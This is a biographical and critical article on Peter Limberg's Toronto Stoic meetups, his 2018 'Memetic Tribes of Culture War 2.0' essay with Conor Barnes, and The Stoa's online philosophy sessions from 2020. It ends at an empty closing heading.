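# Peter Limberg: the memetic tribes essay, The Stoa and later work

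## Stoic meetups and a podcast in Toronto, 2017 to early 2020

Peter Limberg is a Toronto writer and event host. He and Conor Barnes wrote "The Memetic Tribes of Culture War 2.0", a 2018 essay that spread widely online. In March 2020 he opened The Stoa, which hosted live philosophical conversations over video calls. Before both, he ran meetups for people interested in Stoicism, and these help explain his later work.

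Zeno of Citium founded the Stoic school in Athens around 300 BC. Its best-known teaching is that virtue is the only real good. In this view, money and pleasure are fine to have, but they can't guarantee a good life, and losing them needn't ruin one. The Stoics took their name from their meeting place, the Stoa Poikile, or painted porch, a covered colonnade beside the marketplace.

Modern Stoicism is the present-day movement of people who try to live by Stoic philosophy. Alkistis Agio, a leadership trainer who helped organise its 2019 conference, told Greek Reporter that it began at the end of the twentieth century. Part of the organised movement grew out of Stoicism Today, a project that History of Emotions Blog's *The big, messy tent of modern Stoicism* credits to a group of British classicists, psychotherapists and philosophers. A volunteer-run nonprofit, also named Modern Stoicism, runs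 an annual conference called Stoicon and a free online course called Stoic Week, in which thousands of people follow a week of daily Stoic exercises. Local organisers hold smaller events called Stoicon-X, on the model of TEDx. Modern Stoicism's *Stoicon, Stoic Week, and Stoicon-Xs 2019* (2019) put recent attendance at the main conference at 300 to 400. The same half-dozen speakers appear at many of the movement's events.

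### Stoicism Toronto

Limberg's Stoic group was called Stoicism Toronto. In *How Not to Build a Stoa*, a 2025 newsletter entry, he recalls that its second event, in June 2017, was titled "The Stoa". By his account, other Stoic groups only talked about Stoicism, while his tried to copy the stoa, or porch, itself as an open space for philosophical conversation, whether or not the subject was Stoicism.

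He also says that by October 2019 this was the largest in-person Stoic group in the world, and that its openness was the reason. Both claims call for some caution.

The claim that Stoicism Toronto was the largest Stoic group in the world rests only on Limberg's word. Modern Stoicism's *Press Release* for a Toronto conference in September 2019 calls the host "the largest Stoic community in the world", but it gives Limberg's address as the contact, so the organisers probably supplied the wording. Modern Stoicism (2020), which introduced a new Toronto team under the psychotherapist Donald Robertson and Adam Piercey, is better evidence. It ranked Toronto's Stoic community among the largest anywhere, "perhaps the largest", but that claim is softer and concerns the whole city, not Limberg's meetup. Neither page gives a membership figure or a head count, though Toronto clearly had a large Stoic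 community by the movement's standards.

Openness may well have helped, but Toronto had other advantages. Robertson and Chuck Chakrapani, who both write popular books on Stoicism, lived there. Several academics at the city's universities took an interest, and Stoicon had come to Toronto in 2017. The meetup also covered Stoicism itself. Modern Stoicism's *Stoicism Talk in Toronto* advertised a talk by Robertson on love and anger, which people booked through the Stoicism Toronto page.

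Philosophy Now's *Events* listed Limberg as the public contact for the group, which billed itself there as the city's "premium" meetup for Stoic-minded people. He doesn't seem to have run it alone, since the show notes to Spiritual Physics' *The Philosophy of Stoicism Explained* introduce him as "an organizer" rather than the organizer.

Modern Stoicism's 2020 team planned a more conventional group, which would meet one evening a month to read Stoic texts and do contemplative exercises. The team set up a separate Meetup page for it. The announcement doesn't mention Limberg and shows no sign of a quarrel.

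A later remark by Limberg fits the looser approach. In October 2020 he hosted the writer Derek Sivers at an online session. In the transcript, which Sivers published as *The Stoa by Peter Limberg* (2020), Limberg says he "publicly came out as a stoic" only after COVID arrived. By then he had organised Stoic events for three years and had spoken at the movement's main conference. The remark is odd given that history, unless hosting had mattered to him more than the label.

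### Two conferences in 2019

The Toronto conference in the press release was Stoicon-X Toronto, which Limberg organised at the Toronto Reference Library on 8 September 2019. Its theme was practice. The University of Toronto's notice for students, *Stoicon-X Toronto 2019* (2019), explains the theme by noting that most ancient Stoic texts are missing, so nobody is certain how the Stoics practised. Modern Stoics who want a training regime have to reconstruct or invent one. The organisers hoped the day would be a step towards practices that Stoics could do together, in addition to what they did alone.

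Four speakers were on the original bill:

- Chakrapani, on how to be a Stoic "when you don't know how".
- Robertson, on practising like a Roman emperor (his book on Marcus Aurelius had a similar title).
- Massimo Pigliucci, a philosopher at the City College of New York, on practical exercises for a world outside one's control.
- John Vervaeke, a cognitive scientist at the University of Toronto, on the "view from above", an old exercise in which a person pictures their life from a great height until its troubles look small.

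Modern Stoicism's *Stoicon 2019 Videos and Resources* adds a fifth, Steve Beattie, on combining Stoicism with the Wim Hof method, a modern regime of breathing exercises and cold exposure. Its inclusion suggests that the organisers interpreted "practice" broadly.

Modern Stoicism's *Updates About Stoic Week, Stoicon-X Events, and Stoicon* (2019) lists a "Drunken Symposium" at the end of the Toronto day, with no closing time. Tickets cost between CA$79 and CA$99, making Toronto one of the more expensive events. The New York event that month was free with a suggested five-dollar donation, Milwaukee's was free, and London's cost about £16. Attendance in Toronto is unknown.

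Four weeks later, on 5 October 2019, Limberg spoke at Stoicon itself, in Athens. Stoic Insights counted 350 people in the hall at the American School of Classical Studies. Most of the other speakers were academics or authors of books on Stoicism. The programme identified Limberg as "organizer of Stoicism Toronto", which is probably why he was speaking. By his own account, his talk was titled "How to Start a Modern Stoa". Modern Stoicism's page of recordings has videos of eight other Athens talks but not his, so what he said is mostly lost. He later described the talk as the culmination of the Toronto meetups.

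Around the time of the talk, Limberg planned to open a "philosophical coffee shop" in Toronto called The Stoa. It would be a third-wave café (the sort that treats coffee as a craft) that also hosted philosophical events. His 2025 entry is a little inconsistent about when he had the idea. In one passage, it occurs to him while he is presenting in Athens, and in another it is the original vision behind the Toronto sessions. The pandemic arrived five months after the Athens talk, and the café never opened.

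### The Intellectual Explorers Club

Besides the meetups, Limberg had a second project, the Intellectual Explorers Club, which had its own website and podcast. The Club existed by 15 November 2018, when he discussed it in *Memetic Tribes* (2018), an episode of the podcast Expanding Mind. The episode notes list it with Stoicism, "making uncertainty sexy" and "philosophical sandboxes". A philosophical sandbox is a place to adopt an ideology temporarily, as an actor adopts a role, to understand it from inside. There is little information about what else the Club did. Voicecraft, another podcast that interviewed him about the 2018 essay, introduced him as host and producer of the Club's podcast.

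The podcast is much better documented. It later took the name The Stoa, and its listing has 73 episodes, 58 of them released before the online venue opened. Thirteen of those came before the episode with David Brin on 18 January 2019. Limberg was releasing one every four or five days that winter, and at that rate the first would have appeared in about November 2018, the month of the Expanding Mind interview. That date is a guess, and the launch could have been earlier if the first episodes came out more slowly. The pace later slowed, with twenty episodes between mid-January and mid-April 2019, another twenty over the following seven months or so, and only five between 10 November 2019 and 12 March 2020.

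The best-known guests from early 2019 are probably Brin, a science-fiction writer; Vervaeke, who discussed what he calls the meaning crisis; Bret Weinstein, an evolutionary biologist who took part in the period's arguments over campus politics; and Frans de Waal, a primatologist who discussed alpha males and empathy. Their professions have little in common, and the episode titles are a better guide to what Limberg was after. Eight of the twenty episodes from January to April 2019 are about arguing well or getting through the culture war. Robert Talisse, a philosopher, talked about how to argue in an age of unreason. John Nerst appeared as "the erisologist", erisology being the study of disagreement. Luke Archer taught "verbal aikido". Only one title, "Being Stoic in the Culture War", contains the word Stoic.

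A smaller group of guests treated philosophy as something to live by outside the university, among them Andrew Taggart, who describes himself as a practical philosopher. The 2018 essay had already mentioned Taggart, as well as Brin, for a proposal about "disputation arenas", and OpenMind, an online programme for reducing polarisation, whose Caroline Mehl was a guest in March. Limberg seems, to a fair extent, to have invited guests from among his own essay's sources. Any guest list also depends on who accepts, but eight episodes in twenty is a lot for a single theme that is also the essay's.

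The podcast also covered sensemaking, which means working out, usually with other people, what is going on in a confusing situation. This strand became more important from the spring of 2020, when a great many people suddenly found themselves in such a situation. Dave Snowden, who appeared in February 2019, created a well-known sensemaking tool, the Cynefin framework, which sorts situations by how far anyone can trace cause and effect in them. An expert can find the fault in a broken machine, but the causes of a political crisis may become clear only afterwards, so the sensible course is to try small things and watch what happens. Jordan Hall's episode came out four days before Snowden's, and he returned in January 2020. Limberg later called him the "sensemaking general".

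Vervaeke may also be the link to Limberg's one reported academic post. According to the notes for A New Republic of the Heart's *Right Relationship Amidst the Spectacle*, a podcast by the writer Terry Patten, Limberg was an adjunct researcher at a University of Toronto lab on consciousness and wisdom when the pandemic began. The university's *John Vervaeke* page lists Vervaeke as the lab's director. The appointment is plausible, since Vervaeke had spoken at Limberg's conference and on his podcast, but Patten's notes are the only source for it, and they don't describe the work or give its duration. Neither Limberg's own account of these years nor the conference and podcast biographies mention any earlier job or schooling.

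### When The Stoa began

Limberg used the Stoa name for an event in June 2017, before the venue existed. Modern Stoicism also used the word, inviting readers of its pages to look for "a local Stoa near you". By September 2019 Limberg had the web address thestoa.ca, where people bought tickets for Stoicon-X Toronto.

A link to thestoa.ca in Second Renaissance's copy of the 2018 essay is weak evidence that the website existed that year. The copy also mentions that Limberg has been trying out new forms of debate "inside The Stoa". But its author profile describes The Stoa as a digital space, which matches the wording of the podcast's description after it changed its name in March 2020, and someone may have updated the essay at the same time.

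The start date of the online venue is much more certain. Limberg says the first session was on 21 March 2020, with Hall as the speaker, and The Stoa's podcast listing has a recording of Hall's "Situational Assessment" under the same date. When Sivers asked in October 2020 whether the project was sustainable, Limberg answered that it had been around for only seven months, counting from March and leaving out the three years when he ran The Stoa in person in Toronto.

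## Memetic tribes: the 2018 essay with Conor Barnes

*The Memetic Tribes Of Culture War 2.0* (Limberg and Barnes, 2018) made Limberg known beyond Toronto. It was published on the blogging platform Medium on 14 September 2018. Limberg and Barnes argue that the American conflict between left and right has broken up into a fight among dozens of ideological groups. They call the essay a white paper, and it comes with a spreadsheet describing each group. According to early links, it appeared in a Medium series called World Wide WTF or in a publication named after Limberg's Intellectual Explorers Club.

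Conor Barnes is a writer, poet and web developer. He became an anarchist at 18, lived and protested with other anarchists, and eventually left, disillusioned. He told that story in *Sad Radicals*, which Quillette published in 2018, three months after the tribes essay. He has since worked as a software engineer and managed the job board at 80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on careers that do a lot of good.

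### What makes a tribe memetic

Jeff Polet, in *Tribalism and the Sacred Part 1*, traces the word "meme" to Richard Dawkins's 1976 book *The Selfish Gene*. Dawkins used it to mean a piece of culture that spreads by copying, roughly as a gene does. A memeplex is a set of memes that spread together and support one another. Limberg and Barnes take the idea of memes for granted, but scholars still disagree about how much memes explain. At a 2018 conference session, PSA2018's *Reconsidering the Meme's Eye Point of View*, four scholars, including the known critic Dan Sperber, assessed the philosopher Daniel Dennett's defence of the idea.

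They define a memetic tribe as a group of agents with a memeplex that "directly or indirectly seeks to impose its distinct map of reality" on others, along with its morals. The agents can be institutions or bots as well as people. Two contrasts make the definition clearer:

- The red and blue tribes were the two broad camps of American politics, one right-wing, religious and nationalist, the other left-wing, secular and internationalist. Memetic tribes are smaller and often fight their nearest neighbours hardest. The Alt-Right, for example, resents the Alt-Lite, which shares its enemies but plays down race.
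- "Digital tribes" are people who gather online around a shared interest, such as speedrunners, who try to finish video games as fast as possible. They don't want to impose anything. The authors also call them "pacifist memetic tribes", which is a slip, since by their own definition the imposing is what makes a tribe memetic.

The closest the essay comes to a theory is its claim that memeplexes compete for limited room in people's heads, and that those that keep their hosts agitated spread better. The ideal host is therefore a "paranoid ideologue". Limberg and Barnes offer no data for this, but Barnes had seen something like it. In *Sad Radicals* he describes a "paradigm of suspicion" in which activists searched every conversation for hidden oppression. His memoir also contains evidence against the claim, because his attempts to convert people mostly bewildered them, and he had fewer and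 fewer friends outside the movement. Agitation may be better at keeping members than at recruiting them, and the essay does not distinguish between the two.

Limberg and Barnes add that most tribes are "unscrupulously optimistic", meaning that the tribes think large-scale change can solve social problems. They don't credit the phrase, but RealClearPolicy's *My Former Life as a Radical* (2020) traces it to Schopenhauer, by way of the philosopher Roger Scruton. The phrase doesn't fit every group in the essay, since Limberg and Barnes describe incels (men who call themselves involuntarily celibate) as seeing their situation as hopeless.

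### Six crises and four events

To explain where the tribes came from, Limberg and Barnes name six long-running causes, each with its own crisis.

| Cause | Crisis | Claimed effect | Main support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secularization | Meaning | People lack a shared account of how to live | Nietzsche, Charles Taylor |
| Fragmentation | Reality | People can't agree on what is happening | Jean-François Lyotard |
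| Atomization | Belonging | Isolated people long for a group | C. Wright Mills, Hannah Arendt |
| Globalization | Proximity | Incompatible groups can't get away from each other online | Marshall McLuhan, Byung-Chul Han |
| Stimulation | Sobriety | Social media weakens self-control | Research on animal instincts, Tristan Harris |
| Weaponization | Warfare | States and firms exploit outrage | Russian interference in the 2016 election |

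Limberg and Barnes give the meaning crisis their fullest argument. Christianity told believers how the world is and how they ought to live, and science replaced only the first part. Following Taylor, they say that when religion loses its authority, many outlooks compete to fill the gap, and people don't simply settle on a scientific one. A memetic tribe offers one such outlook, a "raft" for people adrift. The phrase "meaning crisis" is now mostly associated with Vervaeke, whom the essay doesn't name.

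Most of the other steps rest on quotation and analogy. The section on the sobriety crisis, for example, opens with a beetle that tries to mate with beer bottles because they look like large, shiny females. The finding is real and illustrates how an instinct can misfire, but it is weak evidence of how far Facebook weakens anyone's judgement. The essay has better evidence for the warfare crisis, including a study by the marketing professor Jonah Berger which found that anger makes people more likely to share things. But the Russian operatives it describes targeted groups that already existed, such as Black Lives Matter and far-right gun advocates.

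The authors conclude that no single crisis produced the tribes but that all six together made them "unavoidable". This is asserted more than argued. There is no comparison with a country that had the same conditions and no tribes. Timing is a problem too. The essay quotes Nietzsche from 1882, McLuhan from 1962 and Lyotard from 1979, so at least three of the causes were old by 2010. If something changed in the 2010s, social media and online propaganda have to do most of the explaining, together with four events that the authors describe as matches to the dynamite:

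- 15 November 2011: the end of Occupy, the protest movement against banks and inequality, after a police crackdown. Its disheartened activists moved from class politics to identity politics, which companies could adopt more easily.
- 26 June 2015: the US Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage in *Obergefell v. Hodges*. Secular liberals had won the old culture war.
- 1 July 2015: Caitlyn Jenner's *Vanity Fair* cover, which made transgender rights the first battle of the new one. The psychologist Jordan Peterson rose to fame by objecting to rules on pronouns, and new centrist groups formed around him.
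- 8 November 2016: Donald Trump's election, which discredited the establishments of both parties and sent people towards more radical groups.

The Occupy step at least has a mechanism, and Limberg and Barnes present it as a proposal. The dates in the third step are wrong. The magazine issue is dated July, but *Vanity Fair* released the cover online on 1 June, more than three weeks before the court ruled, so it can't have been "riding the momentum" of the ruling. On the fourth step, Limberg and Barnes link to an earlier map of the same conflict, Ribbonfarm's *A Quick (Battle) Field Guide to the New Culture Wars* (2018), in which Venkatesh Rao calls Trump "more consequence than cause". The change may not have needed triggers. Scott Alexander's *The Rise And Fall Of Online Culture Wars*, on Astral Codex Ten, describes a slow shift from the internet's "argument culture" of the 2000s to an "echo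 culture" in the 2010s.

Limberg and Barnes call the result Culture War 2.0. They borrow the idea of polarity from international relations, where a bipolar world has two great powers, as in the Cold War, and a multipolar world has several. Culture War 1.0 was bipolar, with a Christian coalition on one side and secular liberals on the other. The new war is multipolar, so attacks can come from any direction and alliances don't last.

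Their chart only partly supports this. It shows plenty of feuds between neighbours, such as the one between the party establishment on the right and Trump's followers. But 16 of the other 32 tribes list social justice activists as an enemy, and most of those 16 are on the right or in the anti-feminist groups. That looks more like a large, loose coalition with a common opponent than a free-for-all.

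Infighting is also compatible with a two-sided war. Schliesser argues in *Going Meta on Culture Wars* (2024) that a culture war works by splitting a dominant coalition with a wedge issue, or by uniting a mixed one. One of his examples is the split among feminists over transgender issues, which Limberg and Barnes also use. On his account, such a split is expected when two coalitions compete, so it doesn't show that the coalitions have disappeared. Limberg and Barnes's essay has no test to distinguish the two explanations.

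### The chart and its awkward cases

The chart describes every tribe under nine headings. One tribe is the Rationalist Diaspora, the loose community around the website LessWrong and Alexander's earlier blog, Slate Star Codex, whose members try to reason more accurately.

| Heading | Meaning | Rationalist Diaspora |
|---|---|---|
| Telos | The tribe's goal | Overcoming bias |
| Sacred values | Values that members won't trade away | Rationality |
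| Master status | The identity that defines a member | Applied rationalist |
| Existential threat | The danger that makes the tribe necessary | Unfriendly AI |
| Combatants | Enemy tribes | Social justice activists, neoreactionaries |
| Campfires | Where members gather | LessWrong, Slate Star Codex, meetups |
| Chieftains | Leaders, theorists and defenders | Eliezer Yudkowsky, Scott Alexander, Robin Hanson |
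| Mental models | Ideas that members think with | Bayes' theorem, effective altruism, cognitive biases |
| Forebears | Intellectual ancestors | Thomas Bayes, I. J. Good |

The spreadsheet lists 33 tribes, and Second Renaissance's *The Memetic Tribes of Culture War 2.0* gives the same count. Rowson's *Awakening the Twelve Tribes of Transformation* and podcast notes give 34, probably because the header takes up the first row, which puts the last tribe on row 34.

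The Rationalist Diaspora is hard to fit to the definition of a memetic tribe. Limberg and Barnes call it an "observer tribe", along with the post-rationalists (Rao's circle, who prize interesting ideas over accurate ones) and the followers of the philosopher Ken Wilber. An observer tribe seeks to impose its views only if "indirectly" in the definition covers ordinary persuasion. But if a persuasive blog post counts as imposing a map of reality, so does most publishing, and very little separates a memetic tribe from a digital one. The other two observer tribes fit even less well, since the chart lists no combatants for either.

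Limberg and Barnes leave out modern Stoics, transhumanists and other groups that they say meet the definition of a memetic tribe but play no significant part in the culture war. They don't explain what Stoics impose on anyone, as the definition requires, though Limberg was running Stoic meetups at the time and was well placed to do so. Inactivity doesn't really explain the omission either, because the chart includes the observers as well as Occupy, which they call dormant. They probably picked tribes by their prominence in online argument in 2018 and fitted the definition to them afterwards.

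Limberg later loosened the definition. *The Metalanguage of the Internet*, a glossary for his newsletter Less Foolish, defines memetic tribes as people and bots that "act and appear tribal around a memeplex". The new definition fits the observers better. It also drops the wish to impose, which was the main thing that set memetic tribes apart in 2018, although he prints the old definition directly underneath.

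The essay's short forecasts for each tribe are easier to check, and some were good. Limberg and Barnes expected the QAnon conspiracy theory to grow among Trump's supporters and to be censored on social media, and both happened. They also expected effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good it can with limited resources, to become more popular and then struggle with the attention. This fairly describes its rise and its troubles after FTX, its best-known donor's cryptocurrency exchange, collapsed in 2022. They were less prescient about the men's groups known as the manosphere, which they expected to keep declining "unless new voices emerge". New voices did emerge, but that condition makes the forecast hard to prove wrong.

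### From proposals to mediation

The essay ends with eight "speculative proposals", which Limberg and Barnes intend as ideas for readers to try, not as policy. The two borrow a model from the psychologist Bruce Tuckman, who held that a new team goes through four stages: forming, storming, norming and performing. The tribes are stuck in the storming stage, where members fight over values and goals. To reach the next stage, they would need to negotiate or separate peacefully.

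Tuckman was describing teams with a shared task, though, and the tribes don't obviously have one. Limberg and Barnes supply one by pointing to risks that threaten everyone, "from rogue A.I. to environmental disaster". The essay mentions rogue AI only there and doesn't develop the point.

The proposals are:

- an oath for public figures, modelled on the doctors' Hippocratic oath, to argue in good faith and admit that they might be wrong;
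- "clean bias", or openness about one's allegiances;
- separate debates for sport and for sensemaking;
- philosophy as a way of life, outside universities;
- memetic mediators;
- "grey pills", Rao's term for relearning doubt after a spell of certainty;
- practice in relating to other people for their own sake, so that tribal loyalties become more fluid;
- workshops to reduce polarisation.

Limberg and Barnes complain that ordinary debates try to entertain and enlighten at once, and do both badly. They propose separate sport and sensemaking debates. Sport debates would be openly combative, and any truth that came out would be a bonus. Sensemaking debates would be for understanding, and could include Limberg's philosophical sandboxes, where people try on an ideology. Between the two, they place the economist Bryan Caplan's "Ideological Turing Test", in which a person tries to state an opposing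 view so well that its supporters think the person is one of them.

Limberg and Barnes recommend "clean bias", which means stating one's values and assumptions openly, for instance in an author biography, over "dirty bias", which means having them while claiming to be neutral. They don't follow this advice in the essay. They don't mention that one of them organised Stoic events or that the other had left anarchism, though the essay praises Stoicism and predicts the fortunes of several anarchist-leaning groups. For the chart they adopt what they call a "view from nowhere", which is close to the claim of neutrality that clean bias is meant to replace. However, they add that they don't consider the tribes equally truthful or moral, and they leave it to readers to judge.

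Of the eight ideas, the memetic mediator lasted longest. A mediator would know several tribes well enough to speak to each in its own terms and seem fair to all of them. Limberg and Barnes admit that they have no existing example. Polet, who directs the Ford Leadership Forum at Gerald Ford's presidential foundation, returned to the idea in *Tribalism and the Sacred Part II* and called such people one of today's most pressing needs, but doubted that they would be easy to find. A bigger difficulty is that mediation is for cases where both sides prefer peace, yet the essay's theory of selection predicts that the most successful tribes will be the ones whose members don't prefer it.

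Limberg developed the idea in "Memetic Mediation: The Hard Problem of the Culture War", published in the online journal *The Side View*. The article emphasises "knowingness", an arrogant confidence in one's own view, more than the essay does. He probably wrote it in 2019 or early 2020, since it refers to "the 2020 election cycle" as still to come. AllSides' *Memetic Mediation*, a listing on a site that sorts news by political leaning, reprints the opening without an author's name and files it under the political centre, but The Stoa's *Mediation Campfire* (2020) credits Limberg and links to the article in *The Side View*.

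By October 2020 The Stoa had a memetic mediation team, which held four training sessions in the Empathy Circle, a method developed by Edwin Rutsch. Participants take turns speaking, and a listener repeats back what they have understood. Rutsch had used it at a 2017 protest in Berkeley. The invitation was to join the team "while they figure out how to memetically mediate the culture war", so after two years it was still unsettled how to do this. The invitation mentions no dispute that the team had mediated.

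### Reception and criticism

The essay had a large readership for its length, which Medium puts at 38 minutes. The saved copy shows 7,900 claps, Medium's version of likes, though one reader can give up to 50. Erik Davis, a writer on religion and technology, interviewed Limberg that November on Expanding Mind and called the episode "a particularly good one". One listener enjoyed the interview but complained that it misrepresented Peterson. The psychologist Gregg Henriques devoted a podcast discussion to the essay in July 2019. Most of this attention came from people already interested in sensemaking or in new forms of spirituality and politics.

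Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum had a direct interest in the essay, which places their movement under the Rationalist Diaspora. The opening post of *Memetic Tribes and Culture War 2.0 (Article Discussion)* recommends the essay as a guide to how effective altruism might spread. One reader who distrusts long articles full of made-up jargon found this one "quite good and sort of amusing". Another accepted the "observer" label but doubted that thinking in terms of a culture war would help effective altruists achieve their goals. A third had used the chart's headings to start conversations, asking people what they thought the purpose of life was and what they feared. This may be the best use anyone has found for the chart, and it works even if the list of tribes is wrong.

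Rowson, a chess grandmaster who directs the research group Perspectiva, called the essay "extraordinary" but wanted a better kind of tribe. He argues that people need to belong somewhere, and that small groups are where they learn new habits and tolerance. He proposes twelve constructive tribes, among them disillusioned activists and scholars who work across disciplines. Limberg and Barnes's definition doesn't easily cover such groups, because it requires a tribe to want to impose its views on others. Polet suggests that if the trouble is that hostile groups are too close together, people may not be "siloed enough", or may have the wrong kinds of silo. But the essay's proposals mostly bring people into closer contact.

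Limberg and Barnes anticipated the criticism that classifying people can change them, which the philosopher Ian Hacking called the "looping effect". Someone who finds their tribe in the chart might reflect on how they came to their beliefs, as Limberg and Barnes hope, but might equally adopt the label and its list of enemies. The risk is greatest where they made up the name, as they did with "Sorters" for Peterson's mostly young, male following. Limberg seems relaxed about this in his later glossary. He writes that such terms shape the reality they describe, and he thinks the effect is humane on the whole.

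*Stoic Vibes, Man* (What Is Emerging, 2023) raised a more basic objection. It argued that sorting people by the memes they use draws attention to what they believe and away from how they believe it, though two people who "love God" may have opposite views. It added that treating people as users of memes may itself be degrading. Limberg had already moved some way towards the same view. In "A Philosophical Report on the Vibe Shift", the article that prompted the piece, he questioned the meme framework itself and advised readers to guard against memes, spend less time on their devices and look for company whose mood they trusted.

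## The Stoa online and the role of steward, 2020 to 2023

Jordan Hall's "Situational Assessment" opened The Stoa online on 21 March 2020, ten days after the World Health Organization called COVID-19 a pandemic. Hall, a technology entrepreneur, was trying to make sense of a moment when, as Limberg recalls, "it felt like the world could end". Hall gave two more assessments, on 26 March and 4 April.

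On 26 March Limberg also renamed his podcast The Stoa, and recordings of the online sessions began to appear there five days later. In an early description, still on Podchaser, The Stoa was a place where people could gather to talk about what mattered most "at the razor's edge of this pandemic". The podcast's current listing has "moment" instead of "pandemic".

### How the venue worked

The sessions ran live on Zoom and were open to anyone. Limberg left many of them unrecorded. He wrote a newsletter and took donations through Patreon, where followers pay a creator a regular sum. By October 2020 he had about 200 patrons, and he told Sivers that he wasn't "really thinking about livelihood too much".

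Many sessions were talks with questions, but others were group exercises, and Limberg didn't lead them all. In The Stoa's *Uncertainment Lounge*, on Thursday 30 September (probably 2021, judging by the weekday), Lisa Norton had people with differing views practise staying with uncertainty together. The notice includes the phrase "negative capability", Keats's term for the ability to stay in doubt without grasping for an answer.

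In 2025, Limberg said The Stoa had more than 700 videos and had drawn thousands of visitors and hundreds of guests. If all those videos came from the public period, The Stoa released about four a week for more than three years. Some came later, so the true rate was a little lower, but still high for a small project. The podcast carried very little of this material, with only fifteen episodes from after the opening, ten of them released by mid-April 2020.

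Limberg also says that the New York Times briefly mentioned The Stoa, but he gives no date or headline. He says regulars called it the "Burning Man of the internet", after the festival in the Nevada desert.

### An hour with Derek Sivers

The transcript of Sivers's visit in October 2020 is the best record of how Limberg ran a session. Sivers had founded CD Baby, an online shop for independent musicians, then sold it and become a writer.

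Limberg began by interviewing Sivers, with about five questions, most of them a sentence or two long. He asked what title Sivers would now give himself, whether he had a writing ritual, and what was "alive for you at the edge of your thinking". Sivers misheard "alive" as "a lie", liked that question too, and wondered whether he could answer both. Between questions, Limberg mostly repeated back what he had understood and added a remark. Sivers did nearly all the talking. He praised Limberg for being "mellow", unlike hosts who work themselves up when they get near a microphone.

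Limberg then turned to questions the audience had typed into the chat, where others could support one with a "plus one". He called on six people by name to unmute themselves and ask their questions aloud, and he let them follow up. One of them, Cody, asked little about Sivers and mainly wanted advice on how the audience could support Limberg.

The session was loosely prepared. When Victor asked about its advertised title, which was on entrepreneurship as a spiritual practice, Sivers said he wasn't sure what "spiritual" meant. Limberg, who had come up with the title and then forgotten it, said, "It's my fault, technically." The loose preparation did little harm, because Sivers later returned to the question with a good answer about starting his company as a favour to friends.

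Near the end, Sivers said that the chat showed 99 questions waiting, and he invited people to email him theirs. The number may have been a count of unread messages, including jokes. Either way, far more people wanted to speak than could, so it mattered a good deal whom Limberg picked.

### The range of guests

Limberg calls The Stoa "the most intellectually diverse place on the internet". That claim can't be verified, but the guests did differ widely. The dates below are podcast release dates, which could be some days after the live session (ten days for Hall's first).

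- 1 April 2020: Robin Hanson, an economist, on deliberate infection. Hanson was arguing that spring that volunteers might catch the virus on purpose, in small doses and in isolation. A small dose might cause a milder illness, and staggering the infections would take pressure off hospitals.
- 4 April 2020: Zachary Stein, a philosopher of education, on "COVID-19: A War Broke out in Heaven". The title echoes the Book of Revelation.
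- 23 August 2020: James Carse, a scholar of religion, with John Vervaeke, on "Playing the Infinite Game During the Meaning Crisis". In Carse's terms, people play a finite game to win and an infinite game to keep the play going.
- 26 August 2020: Daniel Schmachtenberger, who speaks about global catastrophe and how to avoid it, on "Metamodern Stoicism".

Much of the early programme was about what the pandemic might change. Jim Rutt, a retired technology executive, spoke about Game A and Game B, the names Hall and his circle use for the present competitive order and a more cooperative one that might replace it. One of his topics was homeostasis versus hysteresis. A system with homeostasis returns to its old state after a shock, while one with hysteresis stays changed. The distinction suited a question many people had in 2020, whether life would go back to normal.

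Later sessions moved away from the virus. Stephen Jenkinson, a Canadian writer on dying, became a philosopher in residence. Orphan Wisdom's *Interviews* (2021) lists his three-part series, which covered death, marriage, and money and old age. In February 2023 the writer Nadia Asparouhova gave a talk on how people map online groups, which she later published on nadia.xyz as *Mapping digital worlds* (2023). Limberg had asked her to present her map of the "tribes" in the climate debate, but she broadened the subject, partly because she had enjoyed his 2018 map.

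None of the fifteen podcast episodes has artificial intelligence in its title. The known session closest to the subject was probably another by Schmachtenberger, announced in Civilization Emerging's *Psychological Pitfalls of Engaging With X-Risks & Civilization Redesign w/ Daniel Schmachtenberger*. X-risks, or existential risks, are dangers that could end humanity or ruin its future. The notice has no date and doesn't outline his argument. According to America Magazine (2024), Schmachtenberger generally describes humanity in his talks as caught between technological chaos and a dictatorship that keeps order with AI. He hopes for a "third attractor", an outcome that avoids both.

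### Outside judgements

Outsiders have written more about the scene around The Stoa than about The Stoa itself. In 2021 Joe Lightfoot named this scene the "Liminal Web" (liminal means on a threshold). Second Renaissance quotes his description of it as "an emergent subculture of sensemakers, meta-theorists & systems poets". A sympathetic essay, *The Liminal Web*, finds the scene unusually humble and open-minded, and notes that the people in it are wary of belonging to anything. Partly because of this wariness, Limberg, Lightfoot and others held a "death ritual" for the Liminal Web, hoping it would live on afterwards.

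A college teacher writing in America Magazine is much less impressed. The article names The Stoa and Rebel Wisdom, David Fuller's similar channel, as places where the scene gathered. The teacher complains that these "streaming philosophers" rise so far above politics that they lose sight of actual injustice. In the teacher's account, they talk for hours in terms that take hours more to learn, and they rarely discuss racism or sexism except to ridicule the subject. When Vinay Gupta, one of the few non-white speakers in the scene, raised race and colonialism in online Game B discussions, he met hostility and censorship. The teacher asked Hall about the culture wars over dinner. Hall thought about it overnight, then said that the current political debates were "not the hill I want to die on". He also agreed that nearly all his public conversation partners were men.

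Only part of this applies to The Stoa. The article doesn't discuss any session there or mention Limberg. Sivers's session lasted about an hour, with much of the time given to the audience, so the point about three-hour monologues doesn't fit it. Jenkinson's subjects, such as dying and marriage, are not remote from ordinary life. The point about men fits better. Of the fifteen podcast episodes after the opening, fourteen have only male guests, and the exception is a conversation among Bonnitta Roy, Nora Bateson and Ria Baeck. Norton and Asparouhova came later, so the full programme may have been more balanced.

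Chris Kavanagh and Matthew Browne, who host a podcast about online gurus, mocked a Rebel Wisdom film in which Daniel Schmachtenberger, Jamie Wheal and Jordan Hall discuss sensemaking. In the episode notes, Chartable's *Daniel Schmachtenberger, Jamie Wheal & Jordan Hall*, they invite listeners to "operate in 75 simultaneous paradigms". Hall and Schmachtenberger were both repeat guests at The Stoa, though the film wasn't a Stoa event. Limberg knew the reputation for this kind of talk, and described his audience to Sivers as "good looking strangers that get horny over the word meta".

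A more serious worry is that people in this scene agree with one another too easily. In a Stoa clip, Petersonsphere's *In the flow state about dia logos, agape and reverence*, Vervaeke argues that a healthy democracy works like the nervous system, in which one part always pushes the body towards alertness, another always pushes it towards rest, and each corrects the other. He says that, in the same way, his best chance of correcting himself is for someone else to challenge him. The responses in the clip are all praise. The clip is short, and a challenge may have come later, but it shows how warmth can replace the disagreement Vervaeke recommended.

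### What a steward does

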